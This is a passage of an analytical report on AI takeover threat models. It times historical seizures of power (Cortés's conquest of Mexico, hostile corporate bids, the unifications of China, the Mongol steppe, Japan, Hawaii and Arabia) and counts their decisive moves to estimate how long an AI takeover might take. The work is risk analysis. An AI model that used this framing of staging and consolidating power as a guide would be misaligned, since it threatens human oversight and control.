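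Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and many had recently been Aztec subjects. Their support depended on how the war was going. After the attackers' defeat on 30 June 1521, when the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on the main temple, tens of thousands of allies went home. They came back in July as the defenders weakened. Other towns joined only after the siege began. In *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (2004), Cortés describes people from Xochimilco, a city on the lake, offering their allegiance and asking him to forgive the delay. Officers in a coup similarly wait to see who is winning, but over hours rather than months.

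The older story gives the Spaniards most of the credit because Spaniards wrote most of the early accounts. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo describes those accounts as "Spanish men aggrandizing their own story". The indigenous sources are also biased. Allied towns later stressed their own contributions, partly because they wanted rewards from the Spanish crown.

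According to Kirkus Reviews, one of Restall's books presents the fall of Tenochtitlan as mainly the work of indigenous leaders who had been waiting for a chance to rise against Moctezuma. Kokotajlo is puzzled that no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions and ended up on top, and this account suggests an answer. Tlaxcala's leaders did at least use the Spaniards to destroy their greatest enemy, which in 1521 was not obviously a bad deal. They may have been using the Spaniards as early as the massacre at Cholula, a city that had abandoned its alliance with Tlaxcala two years before the killings.

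Cortés still mattered, even with Restall's correction. Tlaxcala had failed to defeat the Aztecs before he arrived, and the boats that closed the lake were his idea. Kokotajlo's argument also gave the allies a large part, as evidence of Spanish diplomacy. He imagines an AI takeover in which one group of humans, guided by AI advisers, defeats another, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. Restall's version of the conquest resembles that scenario more than a war between humans and machines.

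Cortés's allies already had a force strong enough to defeat the empire and reasons to use it, and he spent much of the thirty months persuading them to act together. The thirty months therefore do not include the time needed to build such a force. The allies' grievances were older than his expedition. Ixtlilxochitl, a disappointed prince of Texcoco, had been in revolt since about 1515 and later fought beside the Spaniards. Those years of grievance do not count towards the length of the seizure, under the rule that a grudge is not preparation, but without them Cortés would have needed far longer.

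### Was the conquest over in 1521?

Restall's account contradicts Kokotajlo's statement that Cortés "ruled the place" two years after invading Mexico. When Cuauhtémoc surrendered, there were about a thousand Spaniards in Mexico, the empire had broken up, and Texcoco and Tlaxcala were the states best placed to dominate the region. Spanish captains and their much more numerous indigenous allies kept campaigning in and around the former empire for another 26 years. Restall would date the conquest from 1517, when an earlier Spanish expedition reached Yucatán, to 1547.

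Restall's 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives an even later date, 1697, when Tayasal, the last independent Maya city, fell. The book argues against the belief that Spain controlled the Americas within a few years of arriving, which Restall calls the "Myth of Completion".

| What counts as the conquest | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The siege of Tenochtitlan | 30 May–13 August 1521 | 75 days |
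| Cortés's second attempt on the city | 30 June 1520–13 August 1521 | 13½ months |
| The massacre at Cholula to the fall of the city | October 1519–August 1521 | 22 months |
| Cortés's departure from Cuba to the fall of the city | February 1519–August 1521 | 30 months |
| Restall's conquest period | 1517–1547 | 30 years |
| Cortés's departure from Cuba to the fall of Tayasal | 1519–1697 | 178 years |

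The famous thirty months include both preparation and execution. The massacre at Cholula is a better candidate for the first open move than the march inland, since towns under Moctezuma's rule fed Cortés on the way and told him that Moctezuma had ordered them to receive him well. Counting from the massacre, execution took about 22 months, after perhaps four months of preparation that began with the Totonac alliance. In a coup, the proportions are nearly reversed, with months of plotting followed by a day of action.

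The date of Tayasal's fall does not belong in this measurement, because that Maya city was never part of the Aztec Empire. The date is a good reason not to say that a few hundred men conquered the Americas in a few years, but it is weak evidence of how secure Spanish rule was in central Mexico.

Restall's date of 1547 is more relevant, but it is probably too late to mark the end of consolidation, since some of the campaigns he counts were outside the old empire. An early limit is February 1525, when the Spaniards executed Cuauhtémoc and the other two former rulers of the alliance. Consolidation therefore took between about four and 26 years. In the first of those years, Texcoco and Tlaxcala could probably have driven the Spaniards out if they had joined forces.

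Later epidemics made such a reversal steadily less likely. Kokotajlo thinks disease played only a small part in the fall of Tenochtitlan but a much larger and more direct part later, by reducing the indigenous population until it could no longer compete with the settlers arriving from Europe.

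## How long does a hostile corporate takeover take, and what sets the pace?

Most hostile bids for companies succeed or fail within a few months, though a determined board can drag one out for two years. The buyer acquires shares, and courts will enforce the rights that come with them, whereas Cortés had to keep persuading allies who could go home whenever they liked. A hostile takeover is therefore an unusually clear example of control gained in steps, and the time between steps depends heavily on the law.

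### What does each block of shares give the buyer?

A bidder often starts by quietly buying shares, because the price jumps once people learn of a bid. In the United States, anyone who passes 5 per cent of a listed company's shares and may want to influence the company must disclose the holding and any plans within five business days. Until 2024 the limit was ten calendar days. Elon Musk passed 5 per cent of Twitter on 14 March 2022 but did not disclose it until 4 April, eleven days late, when he already owned about 9 per cent.

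The bidder then makes a tender offer, a public invitation to all shareholders to sell at a stated price, usually well above the market price. The target's board tells shareholders to refuse and adopts defences against the bid. The bidder may respond with a proxy contest, in which it asks shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. Meanwhile, competition authorities decide whether to allow the purchase. Once the bidder owns nearly all the shares, it can force the remaining holders to sell.

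The table shows what a buyer gains at each level of ownership. The American column describes a typical company registered in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies.

| Share of the votes | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Nothing | Duty to disclose the holding |
| 5% | Duty to disclose the holding and any plans | Power to call a shareholders' meeting |
| 10–15% | Triggers a "poison pill", if the company has one | Nothing new |
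| Over 25% | Nothing new | Power to block changes to the company's constitution |
| 30% | Nothing new | Duty to offer to buy everyone's shares |
| Over 50% | Power to elect directors when their terms end | Power to replace the directors |
| 75% | Nothing new | Power to change the company's constitution |
| 90% | Power to buy out the rest without a vote | Power to buy out the rest |

A buyer gains most of the control over a company when it passes half the votes. Below that, a larger stake brings more duties than powers. Under British law, an offer can succeed only if it gives the bidder more than 50 per cent of the votes, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Proposed Takeover Code Amendments*. Bidders usually set the threshold at 90 per cent so that they can buy out the remaining shareholders.

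### Which waits does the law impose?

*Regulation 14E* of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. In April the SEC (2026) cut the minimum to 10 business days for some cash offers, but a bidder from outside the company qualifies only if the target has agreed to the deal. Hostile bids therefore still need 20 business days. A friendly bidder must also go back to 20 if a rival announces its own tender offer.

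The American antitrust agencies also have time to review large purchases before they go ahead. The normal waiting period is 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. In a tender offer the period starts when the bidder files, so the target can't delay it by withholding its own filing. But an agency can extend the wait by requesting more information, which the bidder may need months to supply.

British rules limit how long a bid can last. A possible bidder normally has 28 days after being publicly identified to announce a firm offer or walk away, according to the blog of Ticker, a stock-market app. It then has up to 28 days to publish a formal offer document. The offer lapses if it hasn't succeeded by the 60th day after the document is published, and the last day for paying shareholders is day 74, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. Without extensions, a British bid therefore lasts at most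 116 days from the bidder's public identification to the day-60 deadline. The bidder can bring that deadline forward by giving 14 days' notice, but not to earlier than day 21, according to Shoosmiths' *Changes to the UK Takeover Code*.

The 60-day timetable can be extended, and rules in force since July 2021 make it easier to pause it while regulators review a bid (HSF Kramer, 2021). If two bidders compete, both follow the timetable of whichever published its offer document later. According to the Takeover Panel's *The offer timetable in a competitive situation* (2022), a paused timetable resumes only when the slower bidder has its regulatory clearances.

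### How does a poison pill work?

If someone acquires more than a set percentage of a company's shares, typically 10 or 15, without the board's approval, a poison pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares very cheaply.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each. A bidder buys 15 million and triggers the poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy one new share for $5 for each of their 85 million shares. If they all buy, there are 185 million shares and the company has $425 million of new cash. The bidder's stake drops from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent, and its value from $150 million to about $116 million. Real pills usually offer more new shares than this, so the bidder would lose more.

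The threat of a poison pill is normally enough to stop a hostile bidder. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002), the best-known study of these defences, reports that no hostile bidder had ever deliberately triggered a pill and carried on buying. A board without a pill can adopt one in a day or so. Twitter's board adopted one the day after Musk made his offer.

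The directors can cancel the poison pill at any time, so a bidder who can replace them can remove it. How long that takes depends on the company's rules. At Lotus, a software company, shareholders could replace the whole board at any time by signing written consents. IBM made a hostile offer in June 1995 and began collecting signatures, and the board gave in within a week of the offer. At other companies the bidder has to wait for the annual meeting, which may be up to 13 months away.

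The Takeover Code, which governs bids for British companies, bars directors from blocking an offer in this way unless shareholders approve.

### Why is it so hard to win two elections?

On a staggered board, only some of the directors, usually a third, face election each year. A bidder that wins every contest still needs two annual meetings to get a majority. A bidder that appears just before a meeting waits about a year for control, and one that appears just after waits about two, with an average of 18 months. The stagger causes this delay only if shareholders can't bypass it, for instance by enlarging the board and filling the new seats. Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board without such loopholes "effective".

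Staggered boards were a weak defence before companies had poison pills. A bidder could buy most of the shares and then wait for the board elections, and directors who knew they would lose tended to resign. Once poison pills arrived in the mid-1980s, the bidder had to win the elections before buying the shares. The board then had good reason to resist for another year, because circumstances might change in its favour.

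Bebchuk and colleagues argue that, besides waiting, the bidder has to commit to a price at the first election and stand by it until the second, because shareholders will rarely elect a bidder's candidates without a firm offer.

In their example, a company is worth $100 today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. It would be worth 20 per cent more under the bidder's better management ($156 or $84). Suppose the bidder offers $110. If the company does well, shareholders refuse because their shares are worth $130. If it does badly, they accept, and the bidder pays $110 for a company worth $84 to it. Shareholders would accept $130 in either case, but the bidder would then gain $26 half the time and lose $46 the other half.

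Suppose instead that there is a single election, a year away. The bidder waits just as long, but it can see how the company does before offering a little over $130 or a little over $70, and it makes money either way. The bidder in the first case fails because it has to fix its price a year before it knows the company's value. The defence therefore works by making the bidder commit further ahead, as well as by making it wait.

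Real bidders have more freedom than the one in the example. Oracle changed its price for PeopleSoft five times in 18 months, once lowering it. Shareholders know that a bidder may change its price, so they value a "firm" offer less, but the bidder also gives up less by making one.

The medical-device maker U.S. Surgical bid $18 a share for a smaller company, Circon, in August 1996 and won two seats on its board in October 1997. It would almost certainly have gained control in October 1998, but in June 1998 it agreed to join Tyco, a conglomerate that did not make hostile acquisitions, and dropped the bid. One Circon director had advised the chief executive to fight to the last hour because "something will happen". Circon sold itself that September for 17 per cent less than U.S. Surgical's original bid.

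### What did Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian find?

The study covered all 92 hostile bids for American companies that began and ended between January 1996 and December 2000. Based on their charters and bylaws, 45 of the targets had an effective staggered board. The study also recorded what had happened nine months after each bid.

| After nine months | Effective staggered board (45 bids) | No effective staggered board (47 bids) |
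|---|---|---|
| Still independent | 27 (60%) | 16 (34%) |
| Bought by the first bidder | 7 (16%) | 15 (32%) |
| Bought by someone else | 11 (24%) | 16 (34%) |

The results barely changed when Bebchuk and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the companies, such as size. They also asked takeover lawyers to guess how much an effective staggered board raised a target's chance of staying independent. The average guess was 5 percentage points, while the real difference was about 26.

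Their most quoted finding is that no bidder won the two elections needed to take over an effective staggered board. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 16 of the 45 bids involved a proxy contest, and only the one at Circon reached a vote. The other bidders may have given up because they expected to lose, which would support the theory, or for unrelated reasons.

Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, asks sarcastically whether anyone should be shocked that defences work, but the lawyers' own guesses suggest the finding was at least a little surprising. Bebchuk and colleagues answered Gordon and four other critics with more data, which they say confirmed their conclusions. Studies also disagree about whether the defence is good for shareholders, though their results don't affect how long bids take. The 2002 study estimated that it cost shareholders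 of hostile-bid targets 8 to 10 per cent, while research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) found that adopting a staggered board raised a company's value over the long run.

In the same study, 60 per cent of targets without an effective staggered board had lost their independence after six months, and 66 per cent after nine. Among targets with one, the figures were 31 and 40 per cent. So most of the targets that lost their independence within nine months had done so within six.

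### Seven bids, timed

The table times each bid from when the hostile offer became public. Apart from those for Lotus and Circon, the dates come mainly from general accounts of the bids. The cases are famous and probably more dramatic than average.

| Bid | Hostile offer | Time until the board agreed or the bidder gave up | Further time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM for Lotus | June 1995 | Under a week | Under a month |
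| U.S. Surgical for Circon | August 1996 | 22 months (failed) | – |
| Vodafone for Mannesmann | November 1999 | 11 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Oracle for PeopleSoft | June 2003 | 18 months | Under a month |
| Air Products for Airgas | February 2010 | 12 months (failed) | – |
| Elon Musk for Twitter | April 2022 | 11 days | 6 months |
| Paramount for Warner Bros. Discovery | December 2025 | Under 12 weeks | 7 months |

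Vodafone, a British mobile-phone company, and Mannesmann, its German target, fought mostly over price. Mannesmann's board gave in when Vodafone offered its shareholders almost half of the combined company. The European Commission took another ten weeks to clear the deal.

Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, a rival maker of business software, was slow because of antitrust law. The US Department of Justice sued to stop it in February 2004 and lost in September, 15 months after the first offer. PeopleSoft's board held out for only three more months.

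Air Products, which sells industrial gases, bid for Airgas, which had both a poison pill and a staggered board. Air Products won three seats on Airgas's board in September 2010. Shareholders also voted to hold the next annual meeting in January, which would have cut the wait between elections from a year to four months, but Delaware's Supreme Court struck that down. After reviewing Airgas's prospects, the three new directors agreed with the rest of the board that $70 a share was too little. In February 2011 a Delaware judge refused to make the board drop its pill, and Air Products withdrew the same day. In 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share.

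Twitter's board agreed to Musk's bid within two weeks, but Musk tried to back out in July. Twitter sued to hold him to the contract, and he completed the purchase in October, shortly before the case was due to go to trial.

The most recent case is Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned the Warner film studio, HBO and CNN. In December 2025, Warner agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix, and days later Paramount made a hostile offer for the whole company. Warner's leaders repeatedly backed Netflix until Paramount raised its bid to $31 a share and Netflix dropped out (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). Warner and Paramount signed an agreement in late February. There were nine offers in all, according to DT Next's *Paramount Closes Deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, Creating Media Behemoth*.

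Paramount still needed seven months to complete the purchase, more than twice as long as it had taken to win over the board. The European Commission approved the deal on binding conditions, according to Qazinform's *Harry Potter, SpongeBob and CNN under one roof*. Twelve American states sued in July to block it. CBS News' *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* (CBS belongs to Paramount) reports that they settled after Paramount promised, among other things, to make 30 films a year for the first two years. The sale closed on 6 October 2026.

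Preparation was fairly short in the cases where we can date it. Musk started buying Twitter shares ten weeks before his offer. Air Products first approached Airgas privately about four months before going public. Ellison's company, Skydance, bought Paramount only in August 2025, so he can't have spent much more than four months preparing Paramount's hostile bid. None of the three took longer to prepare than the four or five months typical of the coups timed earlier in this report.

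### How long do bids take on average?

Most published averages mix hostile bids with friendly ones. Successful American takeovers between 1980 and 2005 took an average of about 65 trading days, or three months, from the first public bid to the merger. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, put the average for Australian takeover offers at 94 days in 2021. Excluding one bidding war that lasted 232 days lowers that average to 70, which implies that it covers only about seven offers.

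*The Influence of Intervention Decisions on the Duration and Withdrawal* (Ma, 2024) covers only hostile bids, 1,434 of them worldwide between 1996 and 2020. Bids took longer when the target's directors, its shareholders or a government intervened. They took less time in countries that gave small shareholders stronger legal protection, but bidders there were also more likely to withdraw.

### Do the rules set the pace?

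IBM and U.S. Surgical made hostile bids a little over a year apart, both under American law and both far above the market price. IBM's bid was over in less than a week, while U.S. Surgical's failed after 22 months, largely because shareholders in IBM's target could replace the board at once and those in U.S. Surgical's target could not. In the two most recent bids in the table, most of the time passed after the board had agreed.

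But few of these bids lasted exactly as long as a period set by law. The American minimum for a tender offer is about four weeks, and the average takeover took three months. Much of the extra time went on people's decisions, as directors held out for a better price, shareholders waited to see whether they would get one, and officials considered whether to sue. The rules matter mainly because they determine whose agreement the bidder needs. They can also affect a bid before anyone uses them. Lotus's directors gave in before IBM had won a vote because they could see that it would, much as officers in a coup join the side they expect to win.

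The bidders in these cases do not seem to have planned far ahead either. Ellison could not have known in December that Netflix would drop out in February, and he kept changing his offer until it did. Air Products had to look further ahead because of the staggered board, but it tried to avoid the second year's wait instead of planning around it.

A successful bidder has much less to do to secure its control than Hitler or the Bolsheviks did. Once it owns most of the shares, nobody can lawfully vote it out, and the old directors can't take the company back by force. Vodafone did not buy out Mannesmann's last shareholders until 2002, but they posed no threat to its control in the meantime. The former owners rarely want the company back, since the bidder has paid them for it. The board opposes a hostile takeover, but the bidder still needs the consent of the company's owners, which is more consent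 than most usurpers seek.

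## Do the decades-long unifications by founding conquerors set an upper bound?

A bidder who buys most of a company's shares can rely on the courts to remove the old directors. Conquerors who founded a state by uniting rival ones had no such help and had to defeat or win over each rival in turn. Most of them needed about 20 years or more. If an AI would start from a better position than they did, the time they took might seem to be an upper bound on how long an AI takeover could take.

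Five unifications are documented well enough to time. In the third century BC, Ying Zheng, king of Qin, conquered the six other states fighting for control of China. Temüjin, the son of a minor chieftain, united the tribes of the Mongolian steppe and became Genghis Khan. Three warlords in succession, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, united Japan after a century of civil war. Kamehameha, a chief on the island of Hawaii, brought all the Hawaiian islands under his rule. Ibn Saud, an exiled prince, conquered most of Arabia and founded Saudi Arabia.

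### When did each unification begin and end?

The first open move is harder to date here than in a coup, because states in a region already at war routinely attack their neighbours. Qin had been taking cities from its neighbours for over a century, but we date its first open move to 230 BC, when it began to annex its six remaining rivals outright. Execution ends when the last important rival in the territory falls or submits.

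| Unification | First open move | Control | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qin attacks the state of Han, 230 BC | The state of Qi surrenders, 221 BC | 9 years |
| Mongolian steppe | Temüjin fights his former ally Jamukha, about 1187 | An assembly recognises him as Genghis Khan, 1206 | 19 years |
| Japan | Nobunaga marches on Kyoto, the capital, 1568 | Hideyoshi defeats the Hōjō, the last major holdouts, 1590 | 22 years |
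| Hawaii | Kamehameha fights the heir to his home island, July 1782 | The ruler of Kauai submits, 1810 | 28 years |
| Arabia | Ibn Saud captures Riyadh, January 1902 | Jeddah surrenders, December 1925 | 24 years |

The dates come from general histories, and the early ones for Temüjin are approximate. The median unification took 22 years, about 11,000 times as long as the median coup took to execute.

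Other start and end dates are defensible. Saudi Arabia's usual dates, 1902 to 1932, include almost seven years in which Ibn Saud already held the main regions. Kamehameha held every island except Kauai and Niihau by 1795, after 13 years. Japan's unification took 47 years if it ended when Ieyasu destroyed Hideyoshi's heir in 1615. Qin's took 135 years if it began in 356 BC, with the reforms that made the state strong.

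### How did the founders spend the time?

The next table divides the years in each case by activity. The division is rough because founders often recruited and fought at the same time, and "fighting" includes quiet spells between campaigns.

| Unification | Building a following | Fighting | Recovering or waiting | Holding what they had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | None (inherited) | 8 | 1 | 15, then lost it |
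| Mongolian steppe | 3–4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Japan | 17 | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| Hawaii | Under 1 | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| Arabia | 1 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Recovering and waiting took up 37 of the 102 years of execution, mostly in three long interruptions.

After losing his first big battle, against Jamukha, Temüjin almost disappears from the record for nine years. A Chinese diplomat who visited the Mongols in 1221 wrote that Temüjin had spent several years as a slave of the Jin, the dynasty that ruled northern China. Historians used to dismiss this as an insult, but many now think he did spend much of the period in Jin service, and that Mongol writers left it out because it was embarrassing. He reappeared in 1196 with considerable power. In 1203 he lost badly again, to his own patron Toghrul, but by then he had allies across the steppe he could call on, and he recovered within months. He retreated with his closest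 companions, spent the summer recruiting, and destroyed Toghrul's army that autumn.

Kamehameha spent 15 years trying to take Kauai. Rough seas helped to turn back his first invasion fleet in 1796, and in 1804 an epidemic killed much of his second army before it sailed. Kauai's ruler, Kaumualii, accepted him as overlord in 1810 without an invasion and went on governing the island.

Ibn Saud gained little between 1906 and 1912, when rebels and his own relatives kept him busy, or between 1915 and 1919, after he had lost two battles. Between those periods he began settling nomads in religious colonies, which supplied many of the fighters for his later conquests. These fighters revolted when he tried to stop them raiding his neighbours, and he did not defeat them until 1930.

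Qin recovered fastest because Ying Zheng had inherited a state that could replace an army. LibreTexts' *The Qin Dynasty and the Transition from Ancient to Imperial China* traces that state to a grant of land from the Western Zhou kings, who ruled until about 770 BC. Qin's most important reformer was Shang Yang, chief minister from 356 to 338 BC. According to Shippensburg University's *Birth of Imperial China*, he divided the state into 31 counties under magistrates, created 17 ranks earned by merit, and registered adult men. After Chu destroyed most of a Qin army of 200,000 in about 225 BC, Qin sent 600,000 men the following year, if the ancient figures are right.

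Consolidating power after conquest took anywhere from a few years to a generation. Genghis Khan broke up the defeated tribes and spread their warriors among army units of about a thousand, so that no tribe could rebel together. He also enlarged his bodyguard from 1,150 men to 10,000, all of them brothers or sons of his commanders, who could serve as hostages. His empire later split, but never along tribal lines. Qin conquered much faster than he did, but rebels destroyed the dynasty about 15 years after the last rival state surrendered.

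### The case for a limit of about 30 years

These founders look like a worst case for how long a takeover takes. Temüjin's tribe had abandoned his family when he was a child, and Ibn Saud took Riyadh with a few dozen men. Their orders travelled by horse, camel or canoe. Each rival had its own army and reasons to fight on. An agent with more resources, instant communications and fewer independent opponents should finish sooner, so about 30 years would be the longest a takeover could take.

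A successful unification sets an upper bound on the shortest time needed. Kamehameha unified Hawaii in 28 years, so somebody in his position could do it in that time, and somebody with better ships and no epidemic could probably have done it faster. But that bound applies only to Hawaii, and only to people as lucky as he was, because the table doesn't include chiefs who tried and failed.

The founders' disadvantages also explain less of the delay than they seem to, and transport is the clearest example. Genghis Khan took about 19 years to unite the steppe, then a little over two, from autumn 1219 to November 1221, to destroy the Khwarazmian Empire, which ruled much of Central Asia and Persia. His armies used the same kind of horses in both wars, but by 1219 he had a single chain of command and a corps of siege engineers. The corps included 500 experts recruited from the Jin after he had failed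 to capture one of their cities.

Having many independent rivals can even help an attacker. Zhao, Wei and Chu defeated Qin when they combined against it in 257 BC. Qin later befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones, which worked because its six rivals never combined effectively again. A single opponent can be even quicker to conquer if the attacker gets control of its centre. The conquests Kokotajlo studied took only a few years by his dating, and in Mexico and Peru the Spanish took over empires that others had already assembled.

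The premise about starting with little is better supported. Qin, which started with by far the most, finished by far the fastest. But it took more than a century to build that head start, and an AI's advantages might also come from a long process that nobody counts as part of the takeover.

### Why the longest case is not a limit

Five cases would be too few to set an upper bound even if they were a random sample. If all unifications came from the same distribution, a sixth would have a 1 in 6 chance of taking longer than any of the first five. Getting that chance down to 1 in 20 would require 19 cases. These five are also far from random, because historians remember the founders who finished.

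Human lifespans also keep longer cases out of the sample. A founder who starts at 25 and remains active until 65 has 40 years. If unification takes 60, he dies before finishing and is remembered either as a failed warlord or as the first of several rulers who completed it. A list of single founders will therefore contain almost nobody who took longer than about 40 years, however difficult unification is.

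Japan's unification survived the deaths of two leaders because each time a capable general was ready to seize control, not because Nobunaga had arranged a succession. In June 1582, one of Nobunaga's own generals trapped him in a Kyoto temple, where he killed himself at 47. He controlled roughly a third of Japan's provinces, so judged alone, he would count as a failure. Hideyoshi took over most of his coalition within about two years and completed the conquest in 1590, but he died in 1598 and left a five-year-old heir. Ieyasu won the struggle that followed, became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and eliminated the heir's family in 1615. He died the next year, aged 73.

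An AI that does not age, like the one in IAI's essay, would have no such cut-off, so the longest human project is a poor guide to the longest project it could attempt.

The Mongols are a counterexample to the claim that a better-placed agent needs less time. When Genghis Khan attacked the Jin in 1211, he had a far stronger army than in 1187. He took their northern capital in 1215, but the dynasty survived until 1234, seven years after his death. His grandson Kublai finished conquering southern China in 1279. China was a much bigger target than the steppe, and conquering it took 68 years and three generations from the first attack on the Jin, more than three times as long as uniting the steppe.

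The whole world is much larger than the areas these conquerors unified. Qin's empire covered about 2.3 million square kilometres, or 1.5 per cent of the world's land. Between 1206 and 1227, the area under Mongol rule grew from about 4 million square kilometres to 13.5 million, which was still only 9 per cent. At that pace, the Mongols would have needed another 300 years to conquer the rest. This is not a forecast, because area is a poor measure of resistance and an AI would not have to advance province by province. But it does show that the unification of Arabia in 30 years is weak evidence that 30 years would be enough to take over the world.

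The five unifications show that a successful seizure can take decades, but they don't rule out one that takes longer.

### Did the founders set out to unify anything?

A 20-year conquest requires a 20-year plan only if the conqueror wanted the final result from the beginning. Of the five, only Ying Zheng clearly seems to have wanted it that early. After he took personal control of Qin in 238 BC, he and his advisers planned to annex all six rivals, starting with Han and Zhao while keeping Yan and Qi friendly. Han and Zhao did fall first, and Qi fell last. That suggests they followed the outline of the plan for up to 17 years, although the main surviving history was written more than a century later and may make the plan look tidier than it was.

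Even Qin's outline had no timetable, only an order of attack, and Ying Zheng had to improvise when his first invasion of Chu failed. The plan also can't have been as old as the state-building. Duke Xiao, whom Shang Yang served, wanted to recover land that Qin had lost to a neighbour, and he can't have been preparing for a unification that happened more than a century after his death.

Kamehameha began by fighting for a share of one island. It is unclear when he first aimed to rule all the Hawaiian Islands, but by about 1790 he had invaded Maui and was building a temple that a priest had told him would bring victory over the whole chain. Ibn Saud said he was recovering his ancestors' lands. They had briefly held Mecca in the early nineteenth century, so his goal may have been large from the start, but he didn't invade the region around Mecca until 1924, after its ruler had alienated most of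 his own potential allies.

Nobunaga is a harder case. In 1567, a year before he marched on Kyoto, he adopted a seal usually translated as "rule the realm by force". Historians long took this to mean that he intended to conquer all of Japan. Many now think "the realm" meant Kyoto and the surrounding provinces, in which case the seal would describe a plan for the next few years. Hideyoshi's goals certainly grew. Two years after uniting Japan, he invaded Korea in an attempt to conquer China, and failed.

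Historians disagree most about Genghis Khan. A textbook from Macmillan describes an empire that grew "without any grand scheme or blueprint for world conquest". On this view, each victory brought resources for more war and new threats that seemed to require it, and Genghis came to see his career as a universal mission only as the empire took shape. Other historians argue that the Mongols were acting on a religious goal of ruling the world before he died in 1227.

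The two views are compatible for most of his career, since he could have believed in a world mission at 60 without having had one at 25. In between, he seems to have pursued a series of smaller projects. He began preparing to attack the Jin in 1206, when he learned of their internal troubles, and invaded five years later, mainly for revenge and plunder. According to the historian Christopher Atwood, he decided to conquer northern China outright only in 1214, when the Jin emperor moved his court south. In 1218 he sent merchants to the Khwarazmian Empire, and he invaded it after a governor killed them and the ruler executed his envoy.

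Genghis Khan was an independent leader for more than 40 years, but his longest lead time that can be documented is the five years before the Jin war. That is still much longer than the lead times of Lenin, Hitler and Cortés, which were all under a year. Five years is probably an overestimate, because he spent part of that time subduing other neighbours.

If goals can grow in this way, it is harder to judge whether an agent looks far enough ahead to be dangerous. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions for concern, meaning one long enough for an AI to take power and use it. In 1187, Temüjin would have passed this test for defeating Jamukha, but he would probably have failed it for an empire stretching from the Pacific to the Caspian, because he had no plan to build one.

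## How many decisive moves did these seizures need?

A takeover that needs many separate successes looks unlikely and hard to plan, so the number of decisive moves seems to affect how far ahead an AI would have to think. Each of the five seizures below needed only two or three decisive moves on a strict count, and between four and nine on a generous one. The difference comes mostly from how the counter divides up events.

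A move counts as decisive if its failure would probably have ended the attempt and its success made the seizure much harder to reverse. The counts in the table are judgements, and another reader of the same histories could reasonably change most of them by one or two.

| Seizure | Low count | High count | What drives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's coup, 1973 | 2: Pinochet commits the army; the armed forces take the capital | 5: adds the previous army chief's resignation, the navy plotters' removal of their commander, and the police chiefs' support | Whether each service's agreement is a separate move |
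| October 1917 | 2: winning the garrison; taking Petrograd | 7: adds the Central Committee's vote, the creation of the MRC, the defeat of Kerensky's attack on the 24th, the defeat of his attempt to return, and Moscow | Whether the party's own decisions and the fighting after Petrograd count |
| Nazi consolidation, 1933–34 | 2: the Fire Decree; keeping the army's support in summer 1934 | 8: every stage from the Fire Decree to the merged presidency | Whether a stage counts if Hitler had another way to the same result |
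| Conquest of Mexico, 1519–21 | 3: the alliance with Tlaxcala; the defeat of Narváez; the siege | 9: adds leaving Cuba, the Totonac alliance, grounding the ships, the retreat to Tlaxcala, building the brigantines, and regaining the allies who left during the siege | Whether recoveries and preparations count |
| Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, 2003–04 | 2: antitrust clearance; the board's agreement | 4: splits the clearance into American and European, and adds the support of most shareholders | Whether each consent is a separate move |

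The low counts leave out some famous moments. Cortés's entry into Tenochtitlan in November 1519 fails the first test, because the Aztecs drove him out less than eight months later and he continued his conquest. The Enabling Act is doubtful for a similar reason, since Hitler could have kept using emergency decrees.

### How finely should you divide events?

The table lists the capture of Petrograd as one move. It could be split into a dozen, since the Bolsheviks took the bridges, the railway stations, the telephone exchange and the state bank separately, but those moves would not each be decisive. The Bolsheviks would probably have won even if they had failed to take one of the stations, so taking an individual building fails the first test, although capturing the city passes it.

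Splitting a move into parts raises the count only when every part is essential. Oracle needed antitrust clearance from both the American and the European authorities, and either could have stopped the bid by refusing, so the clearance can fairly count as two moves.

Political scientists have a similar problem with "critical junctures", short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect what follows. Capoccia and Kelemen argue in *The Study of Critical Junctures* that anyone who calls a period critical has to say which institution it was critical for. The Enabling Act was critical for the Reichstag, which lost its control over legislation, but much less so for the presidency, whose powers it left alone. Two historians could therefore agree about every event of 1933 and still count different numbers of decisive moves, because one is asking when parliament lost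 its power and the other when Hitler became impossible to dismiss.

Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to compare junctures. Let P₁ be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ its probability afterwards. The size of the jump is (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂). A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 0.05, even if it comes only hours before the outcome. The full score is also higher the longer the juncture's effects last relative to the juncture itself. They mean the formula as an aid to thought and do not expect historians to calculate scores.

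The formula helps explain why the last step before victory is often unlikely to be decisive. By the time the Bolsheviks arrested the ministers in the Winter Palace, they already had the garrison's support and controlled most of the city. The arrest made their victory official, but it probably raised their chances of success much less than winning over the garrison had.

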